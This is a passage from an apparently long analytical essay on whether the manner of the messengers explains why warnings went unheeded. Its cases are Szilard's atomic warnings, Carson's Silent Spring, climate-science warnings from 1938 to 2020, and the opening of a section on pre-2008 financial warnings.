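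Szilard had all three of the traits that people blame for failed warnings. He was a Hungarian Jew who had fled Berlin in 1933, and he had no permanent post. He expected the worst so consistently that he kept two suitcases packed, as Max Perutz wrote in a review for The New York Review of Books. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, describes him as dazzling, playful and "abrasive at times", and reports that he once wrote on an army security form that his hobby was "baiting the brass". General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, drafted a letter asking for Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused to sign it. Szilard's reputation was well established before 1945, so the timing test cannot rule out his manner as a cause of what happened then.

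### The letter to Roosevelt

In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn, at Columbia University, found that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split more atoms, which would release more neutrons, and this chain reaction might power a bomb. The Columbia physicists first told the US Navy through Enrico Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize. Fermi explained the possibilities "in his cautious way", as Szilard later recalled, and nothing came of it. A Navy adviser telephoned another physicist to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. Szilard asked the Navy for money that July, and it politely refused.

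By then his calculations suggested that a chain reaction would work in a mixture of uranium and graphite, and he was afraid that Germany would buy up uranium from the Belgian Congo. He remembered that his old friend Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so he and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to ask for Einstein's help. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to President Roosevelt, advised Szilard to approach the White House instead and offered to deliver the letter himself. Szilard drafted a long version and a short one, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939. Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* adds that Szilard also chose Einstein because he thought most scientists were afraid of making fools of themselves and Einstein was not.

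The physicists wrote cautiously that it was "conceivable—though much less certain" that a chain reaction would lead to extremely powerful bombs.

Sachs saw Roosevelt on 11 October, and Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting an army colonel told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner, whom Szilard called "the most polite of us", replied that in that case perhaps someone should cut the army's budget. The colonel then said they could have the $2,000 they wanted for graphite. The promised sum grew to $6,000, and the money took about six months to arrive.

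Einstein's name seems to have won a hearing that neither Fermi nor Szilard had gotten from the Navy. But Germany had invaded Poland by then, and someone the president knew delivered the letter, so the signature may not have been the only reason. The response was also small. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

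Early in 1940 Szilard wrote a paper on how to set up a chain reaction and went back to Einstein. Einstein wrote to Sachs, who wrote to Roosevelt, that the paper would be published unless someone held it up. The committee met again in April, and the money came through. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* calls this "political blackmail". It was one of Szilard's more abrasive moves, and it may well have worked. But an admiral was also pressing for a meeting, after the head of Columbia's physics department had approached him.

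Szilard's foreign birth did more visible damage to his case than his manner did. In June 1940 Briggs told an advisory group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner that it would dissolve at the end of the meeting. He explained that Congress might investigate if the government spent half a million dollars on uranium and nothing came of it, and that it would look bad if the advice had come from people who were not "American citizens of long standing". Szilard says the work stood still for six months. In August army intelligence advised against employing Szilard or Fermi on secret work, and described Szilard, who had fled Hitler, as "very pro-German". The project got a higher priority only after British physicists pointed out that a bomb made from uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, was practical.

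In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, and Fermi "really lost his temper". Soon afterward George Pegram, the head of the department, made the same suggestion, and Fermi accepted it. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of messengers, but the obvious difference between the two men was rank rather than style, and Szilard's memory is the only source. The secrecy mattered. Perutz writes that German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which helped keep them from ever achieving a chain reaction.

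### The meeting with Byrnes

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard now feared that using the bomb would start a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He wrote a memorandum saying so, and Einstein again supplied a letter to Roosevelt. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the letter was still unopened on the president's desk when he died on 12 April. Szilard then reached President Truman's appointments secretary through a colleague with connections in Kansas City, near Truman's home town. The secretary read the memorandum, called it "a serious matter" and sent him to James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice whom Truman was about to make secretary of state.

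Szilard went to Byrnes's home in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in late May with Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, and Walter Bartky, the associate director of the project's Chicago laboratory. When Szilard said that the Soviet Union might soon have a bomb, Byrnes answered, "General Groves tells me there is no uranium in Russia." Szilard replied that rich ores were rare, but that a bomb programme could use poor ones, and that a country that large very likely had some.

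Byrnes's other reasons were political. The government had spent two billion dollars, and Congress would want to know what it had bought. He also thought that a show of American power would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in eastern Europe. Szilard came from Hungary, Byrnes said, and surely did not want Soviet troops to stay there indefinitely. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that threatening the Soviets with the bomb would help. He thought the arms race might destroy both countries, and Hungary's troubles looked small to him by comparison.

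In his memoir *All in One Lifetime* (1958), Byrnes wrote that Szilard's "general demeanor and his desire to participate in policy making" had made an unfavourable impression on him. He added that Szilard's companions, Urey and Bartky, were less aggressive. This is better evidence that the messenger's manner grated than most cases offer, because it comes from the man who rejected the warning. But Byrnes also objected to Szilard's wish for a say in policy, and a gentler physicist making the same request would have provoked that objection too. Urey and Bartky did not persuade him either. According to the Nuclear Museum, he flatly refused to show Truman the memorandum.

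Einstein signed both the 1939 letter and the 1945 one, though in 1945 he could only vouch for Szilard, because secrecy kept him from knowing what the warning was. In 1939 Szilard was offering the government a weapon before its enemy got one, for a few thousand dollars, whereas in 1945 he was asking it to hold back a weapon it had already paid for, during a war, and to give up an advantage over a rival.

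More tactful people had already tried something similar. In 1944 Niels Bohr, the most revered physicist in Europe after Einstein, urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to consider sharing the technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for international control. According to Byers, Roosevelt listened sympathetically and Churchill angrily refused, and in September the two signed a memorandum rejecting the idea. Churchill complained about Bohr's hair and told his science adviser that Bohr ought to be "confined", which is much what Groves wanted for Szilard. That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research, advised Stimson that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. Both men later sat on the committee that recommended using the bomb.

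### The Franck Report

The army was furious about the trip to Spartanburg. To calm things down, Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, appointed a committee to examine whether and how to use the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate whom colleagues respected, chaired it, and Szilard was one of its seven members. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by disclaiming any authority on national and international policy, then argued in terms of American self-interest.

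They first argued that the American lead would not last. Secrecy could protect it for only a few years, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic physics. Controlling the uranium supply would not work either, because the chance that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land had no large reserves was "too small to serve as a basis for security". Building more bombs than a rival would not protect American cities from a surprise attack, and might tempt a frightened rival to strike first. Only an international agreement could protect them, but dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would make other countries unwilling to trust the United States. They therefore proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

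The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought an international agreement on nuclear weapons was impossible. It argued that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should want it to start as late as possible. Without proof that a bomb worked, other governments would join only reluctantly, and the delay would give the United States time to build a substantial stockpile.

Compton passed the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering note, which Byers reads as an attempt to blunt its effect. Compton complained that the committee had not mentioned the lives that using the bomb might save, though it had weighed "the saving of American lives" against the loss of trust. Four days later a panel of four leading physicists, including Compton, recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military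 use" (Science Panel, 1945). Army censors inked out some sentences in the Franck committee's report, and Szilard never learned whether Stimson read it.

A sober report by a well-regarded committee therefore did no better than Szilard had done at Byrnes's house. The comparison is a flawed test of whether the messenger mattered, however. Szilard helped write the report, and its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan came from him and Franck, according to the man who drafted the text. More seriously, the report came too late, because on 1 June, ten days before its date, the committee advising Stimson had already agreed, on Byrnes's recommendation, that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. The scientists were also divided on the merits. Many respected physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, put the war first.

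Szilard's last attempt accidentally tested the effect of tone. In July he circulated a petition calling on Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people signed. Some colleagues said they would sign something milder, so he wrote a version that allowed the bombs' use if Japan refused published terms of surrender, and 70 signed. Franck and others would support it only if it went through official channels. Szilard agreed, to his regret. Groves held the petition for a week, and it never reached the president.

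### What the physicists got right

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Franck's committee had estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, which was right to within months, though the committee did not foresee how much Soviet spies would help. Groves and Byrnes were wrong about uranium, because the Soviet Union found what it needed, partly on its own territory and partly in the countries its troops occupied. Szilard also wrote in a draft of his 1945 memorandum that rockets might one day drop atomic bombs on American cities from great distances, which became possible in the late 1950s.

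The claim that using the bomb would start the arms race is weaker. Perutz points out that Stalin had ordered work on a Soviet bomb in 1942, so holding back in 1945 could not have prevented the race. Holding back might have slowed it, since Stalin greatly expanded the programme within weeks of Hiroshima. The destruction of both countries, which Szilard feared most, has not happened.

Szilard's 1939 warning, which officials acted on, fits its reputation less well because the danger turned out smaller than he feared. Germany did set up a bomb project, but it never came close to building a bomb. Roosevelt's government was still right to take the risk seriously, given what anyone knew then. The danger that officials set aside turned out much as Szilard had described it.

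### *Silent Spring*

Rachel Carson was a marine biologist with a master's degree in zoology. She had worked for the US government's fisheries and wildlife service for about sixteen years, eventually as its chief editor. Her book *The Sea Around Us* (1951) made her famous. The New Yorker serialised *Silent Spring* in June 1962, and Houghton Mifflin published it that September. The book is about the long-lasting insecticides, such as DDT, that farmers and officials were then spraying over fields, forests and suburbs. American production of synthetic pesticides grew more than fivefold between 1947 and 1960.

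Carson explained the danger through cases. At Clear Lake in California, officials had tried to get rid of a gnat by adding DDD, a relative of DDT, to the water at about 0.02 parts per million. The chemical built up to about 5 parts per million in plankton, and to higher levels in the fish that ate the plankton and the fish that ate those fish. Western grebes, diving birds that live on fish, had 1,600 parts per million in their fat. More than 1,000 pairs had nested there before the treatment, and about 30 pairs were left in 1960.

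Carson included more than fifty pages of sources in *Silent Spring*, and specialists had read chapters in draft. "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used", she wrote. She objected to people using them indiscriminately and in ignorance. But her prose was vivid and partisan. The book opens with a fable about a town where a white powder has killed the birds, though Carson tells readers that no single community had suffered everything in it. One chapter is called "Elixirs of Death", and she wrote that the ideas behind applied entomology belonged to the "Stone Age of science". She was occasionally rude about the discipline, but far less abusive than Semmelweis was in his open letters.

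Carson's critics made her sound much wilder than she was. The president of a company that made DDT told The New York Times in July 1962 that she wrote as "a fanatic defender of the cult of the balance of nature". That August, the pesticide manufacturer Velsicol wrote to her publisher, hinting at "sinister influences" behind attacks on the chemical industry. Time magazine's reviewer called her case "hysterically overemphatic" and her book an "emotional and inaccurate outburst". In *Chemical & Engineering News*, under the headline "Silence, Miss Carson", the biochemist William Darby contrasted her qualifications with those of the scientists he thought she had ignored, and advised readers to ignore the book.

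Critics accused Carson of being emotional, of prophesying and of being an outsider. Only the last charge had much basis, since she held no scientific post and no doctorate. The complaints also came from people who had something to lose, and some came before the book was out. In April 1963, CBS broadcast a programme on the dispute, and viewers could judge for themselves. Carson spoke quietly and qualified her claims. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist speaking for the pesticide industry, said that if people followed her teachings "we would return to the Dark Ages". Monsanto had already published a parody, *The Desolate Year*, in which insects overrun an America without pesticides.

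### Criticism on the merits

Other reviewers had better arguments. Ira Baldwin, a bacteriologist who had chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on pest control and wildlife, reviewed the book in *Science*. He admired the writing but called the book a "prosecuting attorney's impassioned plea" that left out the benefits of pesticides. His criticism was fair. Carson said little about the crops that insecticides saved or the many lives DDT had saved from malaria and typhus, and when she did discuss insect-borne disease, she mostly warned that mosquitoes were becoming resistant. In *Scientific American*, the Cornell University ecologist LaMont Cole called her selection of examples partisan, but he was glad that somebody had written the book and found its errors of fact "infrequent, trivial and irrelevant" to the main theme.

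The chapters on cancer in *Silent Spring* have aged worst. Carson relied heavily on Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who thought that industrial chemicals were a major and neglected cause of cancer and played down the role of smoking. She also described patients who developed leukaemia after using insecticides, but individual cases cannot establish a cause. Later research has not found that pesticides caused a general rise in cancer, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans in 2015.

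Carson's evidence on birds has held up much better, although nobody knew the mechanism when she wrote. The British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe reported in 1967 that the eggshells of birds of prey had thinned since the 1940s, and later experiments traced this to a breakdown product of DDT. Critics have also blamed Carson for malaria deaths after governments gave up DDT. The charge is weak, because the American ban of 1972 did not cover use against disease and she had not called for a ban on that use.

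### The president's advisers

Asked about pesticides at a press conference in August 1962, President Kennedy said his officials were looking into them, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". A panel of his Science Advisory Committee published *Use of Pesticides* on 15 May 1963. The panel said that farmers and health officials had to keep using pesticides, and it gave more attention to their benefits than Carson had. It also found that federal agencies knew too little about long-term effects and that people had been "generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides" until her book came out. It concluded that eliminating persistent toxic pesticides "should be the goal". *Science* called the result "a fairly thorough-going vindication" of her thesis. In 1964 Congress ended a rule that had let manufacturers keep selling a product after the government refused to register it.

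The name-calling did not prevent this. Carson had millions of readers before most of her critics had published anything, and Kennedy's panel could check her claims against the government's own data, whatever Time thought of her tone. Carson was also lucky. In July 1962, between the serial and the book, Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had deformed thousands of babies abroad and that one sceptical federal reviewer had kept it off the US market. The idea that a chemical could do hidden harm even if it seemed to have been approved was therefore fresh in their minds.

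Two other authors complicate the comparison. Murray Bookchin covered much of the same ground in *Our Synthetic Environment*, which he published under a pseudonym a few months before *Silent Spring*, and few people noticed. Robert Rudd, a zoologist at the University of California, wrote a drier and more academic book, *Pesticides and the Living Landscape*. Hostile reviewers delayed it until 1964, when the government had already begun to act. Carson's fame and the vivid writing that her critics held against her probably each explain part of the difference in reception.

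## Climate warnings, 1938 to 2020

President Kennedy's advisers could check many of Rachel Carson's claims within a year. Forecasts of global warming take decades to check, so officials had to rely even more on their opinion of the forecasters, whose styles differed greatly. Guy Callendar was a soft-spoken engineer with no scientific post. Nine eminent climate scientists and oceanographers wrote the Charney report. John Mercer was an established glaciologist who wrote about disaster. James Hansen directed a NASA laboratory and was later arrested at a coal protest.

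### A steam engineer among the meteorologists

In February 1938 Callendar told the Royal Meteorological Society that people were warming the planet by burning fuel. Working by hand in his spare time, he had compiled temperature records from 147 weather stations and old measurements of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. He found that land temperatures had risen by about 0.3°C since 1880 and that the amount of CO2 had gone up by about 6 per cent. He calculated that the extra CO2 had caused about half of the warming.

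Sir George Simpson, who would soon head the society, called the link "rather a coincidence". He added that a non-expert could not properly appreciate how the circulation of the atmosphere affects its absorption of radiation (Perkowitz, 2021, *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change*). This sounds like a snub, and Perkowitz suggests that Callendar's standing may have influenced his critics. But Simpson also had a real objection, that Callendar had calculated how heat moves through the air as radiation and had left out convection, the rising of warm air from the surface. Other discussants doubted Callendar's CO2 figures, with some reason, since wind from a factory or a flock of sheep could change early readings.

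Most experts also relied on two older arguments. A 1900 laboratory test in Sweden had seemed to show that a little CO2 already blocks nearly all the infrared radiation it can, so adding more would make no difference. Water vapour also appeared to absorb the same wavelengths. Both arguments fail because the atmosphere is made of layers. Heat escapes to space from the thin, dry upper air, and extra CO2 raises the height from which it escapes. The higher air is colder and radiates less, so the surface warms until outgoing heat again balances incoming sunlight. Callendar understood part of this, but nobody had the measurements to settle the matter.

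Scientists had already used the same arguments to reject the idea when it came from someone much more eminent. Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist who later won a Nobel Prize, calculated in 1896 that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the world by 5 to 6°C. After the laboratory test, the few scientists interested in the question decided that he was wrong. He replied with a long paper that was scathing about the measurements, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. Callendar may have met some condescension as an outsider, but Arrhenius, a famous insider, also failed to persuade other scientists.

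The scientists who brushed Callendar aside "were reasoning well enough", according to The Discovery of Global Warming's *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2011). His temperature record was very good, and Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, found a correlation of 0.81 between his yearly figures and a modern reconstruction. But natural causes probably produced much of the warming he had found. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, write that human influence rose above natural variability in the 1970s.

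Callendar's case is also odd to count as a failed warning, because he thought warming would do good. He wrote that it would help farmers in the north and delay the return of "the deadly glaciers". He expected only 0.16°C of warming by the end of the century, but about 0.6°C occurred. In *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*, Anderson, Hawkins and Jones attribute the shortfall to his low estimates of future CO2 and his omission of other gases. With realistic figures, his equations give 0.52°C.

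In 1960 Callendar listed reasons why leading climate scientists disliked his theory, ending with "They did not think of it themselves!" By then they were changing their minds, for reasons that had little to do with him. Better infrared measurements, many a by-product of military research, had shown gaps in the absorption bands. The physicist Gilbert Plass ran the calculation on a computer in 1955, and from 1958 Charles Keeling's instruments in Hawaii showed CO2 rising every year.

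### Mercer's disaster

In January 1978 John Mercer, of Ohio State University's Institute of Polar Studies, published a paper in *Nature* with "a threat of disaster" in its title. The West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock as much as 2,500 metres below sea level, and Mercer argued that it can exist only while floating ice shelves hold it in place. In midsummer the air at the front of the two largest shelves was about 4 to 5°C below freezing. A local warming of about 5°C could therefore start to destroy them, and the ice behind them would follow, raising the sea by about 5 metres. The best climate model of the time gave more than 10°C of warming at that latitude for a doubling of CO2, which Mercer expected within about 50 years if fossil fuel use kept growing as it had.

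Mercer was less certain than his paper's title suggests. He repeated the modellers' warning not to take their numbers at face value, and he mentioned an expert who thought a better model might even show cooling. He also accepted that there was not yet unequivocal evidence that CO2 had warmed the world.

Other scientists had already published views that conflicted with Mercer's. The oceanographer Roger Revelle and his colleagues thought that the direct effect of warming on Antarctica would be minimal, and the meteorologist Bert Bolin expected the ice to respond over millennia. Mercer's alarming language cannot have caused these disagreements, since he was replying to them. It may still have affected how people received his paper, and Hansen later said that it had.

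The Toledo Blade's *Eccentric OSU scientist vindicated on melting, global warming predictions* (2014) appeared shortly after two research teams concluded that the retreat of glaciers in part of West Antarctica probably could not be stopped. "Vindicated" is fair as far as the ice sheet's vulnerability goes. Mercer had also said that the break-up of ice shelves along the Antarctic Peninsula would be an early sign of danger, and large shelves there collapsed in 1995 and 2002.

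His timing looks much worse. CO2 rose by roughly a quarter between 1978 and 2024, far short of doubling. The main damage so far has come from warm seawater melting the shelves from below, which he had treated as one of several threats. Benn and Sugden (2021), in *West Antarctic ice sheet and CO2 greenhouse effect*, review the newer evidence and expect several metres of sea-level rise over centuries to millennia if warming exceeds 1.5 to 2°C.

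### The Charney report

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable forecasts of warming were. Nine scientists under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met at Woods Hole that July. Their short report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. They based this range mainly on the results of two modelling groups, one of them Hansen's, and widened it at each end to allow for error.

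Charney's group could not point to observed warming because, as the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* notes, temperature records going back to the 1880s did not yet show a definitive trend. The scientists wrote that they had tried and failed to find any overlooked physical effect that would make the projected warming negligible. They also thought that the oceans might delay the warming for decades. In a foreword, the meteorologist Verner Suomi therefore warned that waiting to see "may mean waiting until it is too late".

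The earlier forecast has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

### Hansen in the Senate

On 23 June 1988, Washington was having a record heatwave and much of the country was in drought. Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, told a Senate committee that the world was warmer than at any time since instrumental records began, and that the warming was now large enough to blame on the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". His simulations indicated that the effect was already large enough to change the odds of extreme events such as summer heatwaves.

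Newspapers emphasised another figure, 99 per cent, which was Hansen's confidence that a persistent rise in temperature was under way (Revkin, 2008, *Endless Summer*). The world was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1951 to 1980 average, roughly three times the usual year-to-year variation, and he put the probability of that happening by chance at about 1 in 100. People soon conflated his claims. *Hansen to Congress*, in the magazine of Columbia, the university where he taught, said he was 99 per cent certain that pollution was causing droughts and heatwaves. But he had told the senators that they could not blame that summer's drought on the greenhouse effect, according to a 1988 report that the Associated Press (2018) republished for the anniversary.

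Hansen invited some of the trouble. "It is time to stop waffling so much," he told reporters, according to Time. "The evidence is pretty strong that the greenhouse effect is here."

Many of his colleagues disagreed with the second conclusion. The journalist Richard Kerr covered a workshop of climate scientists in May 1989 for *Science*, under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". The modeller Michael Schlesinger told Kerr that Hansen had made people think scientists had detected the greenhouse effect with certainty, when confidence in detection was "down near zero". The oceanographer Tim Barnett pointed to how much the climate varies from decade to decade.

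Barnett's point was strong. Hansen had measured natural variation over only 30 years, and a climate that drifts over longer periods can produce a large warming by itself. This had probably happened before 1940, when Callendar made the same inference too early. Also, showing that a warming is unlikely to be due to chance does not show its cause.

The colleagues were not claiming that greenhouse warming was absent, though. One participant guessed that in a secret ballot most of them would say it was probably there. All Our Yesterdays' *June 2, 1989* (2022), a blog on climate history, calls Kerr's piece a good article with a bad title for much the same reason. The IPCC wrote in 1990 that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more, and in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence". Hansen reached the right conclusion about seven years before the field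 was ready to agree, but that does not mean the evidence he had in 1988 justified his confidence.

Hansen's forecasts have a mixed record that is better than his critics expected. In 1988 his group published three scenarios for future emissions and called the middle one, Scenario B, the most plausible. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and Schmidt, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and the number rose to 14 after adjustment for differences between assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate.

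Scenario B ran about 50 per cent too warm, mostly because it assumed more methane and CFCs than actually accumulated. CFCs are the refrigerant gases that governments restricted to protect the ozone layer. The model warmed by about the right amount for a given amount of gas. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers, had succeeded Hansen at his NASA institute, but anyone can repeat the comparison with public data.

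Hansen's harshest language came much later. In 2007 he compared coal trains to boxcars headed to crematoria, and in 2008 he said that the heads of fossil-fuel companies should stand trial for crimes against humanity and nature. The Zinn Education Project's *June 23, 1988* quotes him calling coal-fired power plants "factories of death" and notes that police arrested him at a protest against a mining company in 2009, on the 21st anniversary of the Senate hearing. None of this can explain what his colleagues or the government did in 1989. In a memoir draft, Hansen (2024) describes himself as having a "mild, quiet, personality, but occasional bursts of anger".

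In 1989 the scientists complained about Hansen's certainty, which fits the prophetic trait better than the abrasive one. As with Semmelweis's claim of a single cause, style and evidence are hard to separate here. Survey experiments have mostly found that climate scientists lose little credibility with the public by urging action, but Hansen's critics were other scientists.

### Scientists who said too little

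In 1957 Roger Revelle worked out that the sea would absorb far less extra CO2 than scientists had assumed, because seawater's chemistry resists change. He put this in one understated paragraph that nearly contradicted the rest of his paper. The historian Spencer Weart, in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, found the paragraph taped onto Revelle's draft, and reports that geophysicists took several years to grasp what it meant. It was easy to miss, like the hedged foreign-policy warnings that Meyer and his colleagues found.

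In *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise*, Hansen (2007) argued that such understatement is a habit and that scientists have reasons for it. In his account, a researcher who raises a false alarm is penalized at once, while one who is too cautious is penalized much later, if at all. He also described a "John Mercer effect" in which, as he remembered it, scientists who called Mercer's paper alarmist seemed more authoritative and did better at getting research money. He added that the US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his group after it published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels.

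These are the recollections of an interested party, and he gave no figures on who received grants. He also chose a risky example. To show how far off cautious estimates might be, he supposed that the water added by melting ice would double every decade, raising the sea by about 5 metres by 2095. He admitted that he could not prove the doubling time. In 2021 the IPCC's likely range for sea level rise by 2100 was about 0.3 to 1 metre, although it could not rule out 2 metres if emissions were very high.

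Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, looked for the habit of understatement in published forecasts. They drew on studies that compared IPCC projections with later measurements. One, by Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues, found that sea level rose about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate was under 2. They also examined how scientists had handled West Antarctica. In its 2007 report, the IPCC left possible rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level range because nobody could model them well. The IPCC stated this omission, but many readers saw only the range, which stopped at 59 centimetres.

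Their other case was the ozone layer. In February 1992 NASA scientists told the press that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The stratosphere warmed, no hole appeared, and commentators accused the scientists of scaremongering. Brysse and her colleagues think that such experiences, together with scientists' ideals of restraint and dispassion, tend to make their forecasts less dramatic.

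There is good evidence that scientists underestimated sea-level rise. It is much less clear that fear of seeming alarmist was the cause, because a model that leaves out a poorly understood process will often give too low a number anyway. Scientists also did not underestimate every aspect of climate change. Hausfather and his colleagues found no consistent tendency for models to underestimate global warming, and Brysse's group acknowledged some overestimates. In 2007 the IPCC published a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which it had to withdraw. The safest reading is that scientists have tended to understate dangers they could not yet calculate, such as the collapse of ice sheets, and have estimated the others well.

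### Industry, cost and doubt

Organised opposition to climate science started late, in 1989, when companies and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition to lobby against emission limits. Hansen's testimony had by then made limits a real possibility. Such opposition therefore cannot explain the reception of Callendar or Mercer, or the lack of action in the decade after the Charney report. From 1989 on, the coalition and allied groups worked hard to make the science look weaker than it was.

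Some critics attacked Hansen. In 1998 Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who received money from fossil-fuel companies, told a House committee that Hansen's 1988 forecast had failed badly. He showed only Scenario A, which had the fastest growth in emissions, and left out the one Hansen had called most plausible. Meadows (1989) had already collected headlines such as "High Cost of Greenhouse Hysteria".

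Opponents accused Hansen of alarmism because he gave them something to quote, but they also attacked quieter scientists on other grounds. Ben Santer led the chapter behind the cautiously worded finding of a "discernible human influence" on climate in the IPCC's 1995 report. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused him in The Wall Street Journal of corrupting peer review by changing the text after a meeting. Santer had made the changes in response to comments, as the panel's procedures required, and its leaders defended him. In 2009 hackers published the e-mails of Phil Jones, one of the two researchers who later confirmed Callendar's temperatures. Several inquiries found no fraud, although one criticised his unit for not being open enough.

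Exxon's own scientists are an even better test, because they warned their managers in private. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, found that between 63 and 83 per cent of their projections from 1977 to 2003 proved accurate. In public the company stressed uncertainty and supported the lobby group. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone, and Oreskes is a long-standing critic of the industry. Still, this looks much like TEPCO's neglect of its own engineer's tsunami study, and the messenger's manner doesn't explain either company's response.

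Real uncertainty explains much more of the resistance to climate warnings before 1988 than after the mid-1990s. Much of the northern hemisphere had cooled since 1940, and a sensible official in 1979 could see that the forecasts rested on two crude models. After the mid-1990s the evidence was much better, yet resistance in the United States had hardened.

### What the hearings and reports achieved

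The Charney report led mostly to further study. In 1980 Congress passed a law that asked the National Academy for a fuller study of CO2 and also subsidised synthetic fuels, many of which would have released more CO2 than oil. The study appeared in 1983 and recommended "caution, not panic". Its forecasts were close to Charney's, but the Reagan administration cited its calm tone as a reason to do nothing beyond research.

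Hansen's 1988 testimony got a faster response. Within weeks, according to Columbia Magazine, several members of Congress had sponsored bills on CO2, and George H. W. Bush was promising international action if he became president. Hansen had already testified to the Senate in 1986 and 1987 with little effect, which allows an unusual comparison between attempts by the same messenger. Richard Besel, who studies scientific communication, notes that in 1988 Hansen talked less about methods and put his results more simply. His plainer delivery probably helped, but the results were also stronger, and Hansen (2021), in *1988*, writes that "Mother Earth was the star," giving the most credit to the weather.

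The attention did not last long enough to produce limits on emissions. In May 1989 officials in Bush's budget office rewrote Hansen's Senate testimony to cast doubt on his model's results, and he told the senators what they had done. That November, at a conference of more than 60 countries in the Netherlands, the United States helped block a binding target. In *Losing Earth*, excerpted by Columbia Engineering, Nathaniel Rich blames a general human reluctance to accept costs now for later generations. Critics replied that he was too easy on the White House and the industry, but on either account the obstacle was the cost of acting.

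The cautious tradition lasted longer. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, after planning that began before Hansen's testimony, and its slow, heavily reviewed reports supplied the scientific basis for the climate treaty of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. The reports have not brought emissions under control either, and the world released about two-thirds more CO2 from fossil fuels in 2019 than in 1988. In July 1997, two years after Santer's carefully worded finding, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits. The senators objected to the cost and to who would pay it, and scientists could not have answered those objections by being more polite.

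## Financial-crisis warnings, 1998 to 2009

In the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, several people warned American officials about weaknesses that later made it worse. Their cases test the effect of style better than those of the climate forecasters, because these people spoke within a few years of one another and often to the same listeners. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, from 1987 to 2006, heard several of them. Some were courteous insiders, and one was a professor whom journalists called "Dr. Doom".

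The crisis began with American mortgages. Lenders had sold home loans to investors around the world, and when house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, nobody could tell which firms would bear the losses. Banks grew afraid to lend to each other, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and governments rescued many other firms.

### Brooksley Born's questions

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. A company with a variable-rate loan might agree with a bank to swap its payments for fixed ones, to protect itself from rising rates. Traders can use the same contract to gamble on rates. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, which publish prices and make both sides put up money. Two parties can also make a deal privately, or "over the counter", and in the 1990s dealers did not have to report those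 deals to anyone. By 1997 the private market had more than doubled to an estimated $28 trillion, according to Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*. That figure is notional value, the sum used to calculate payments, which is far larger than the payments themselves.

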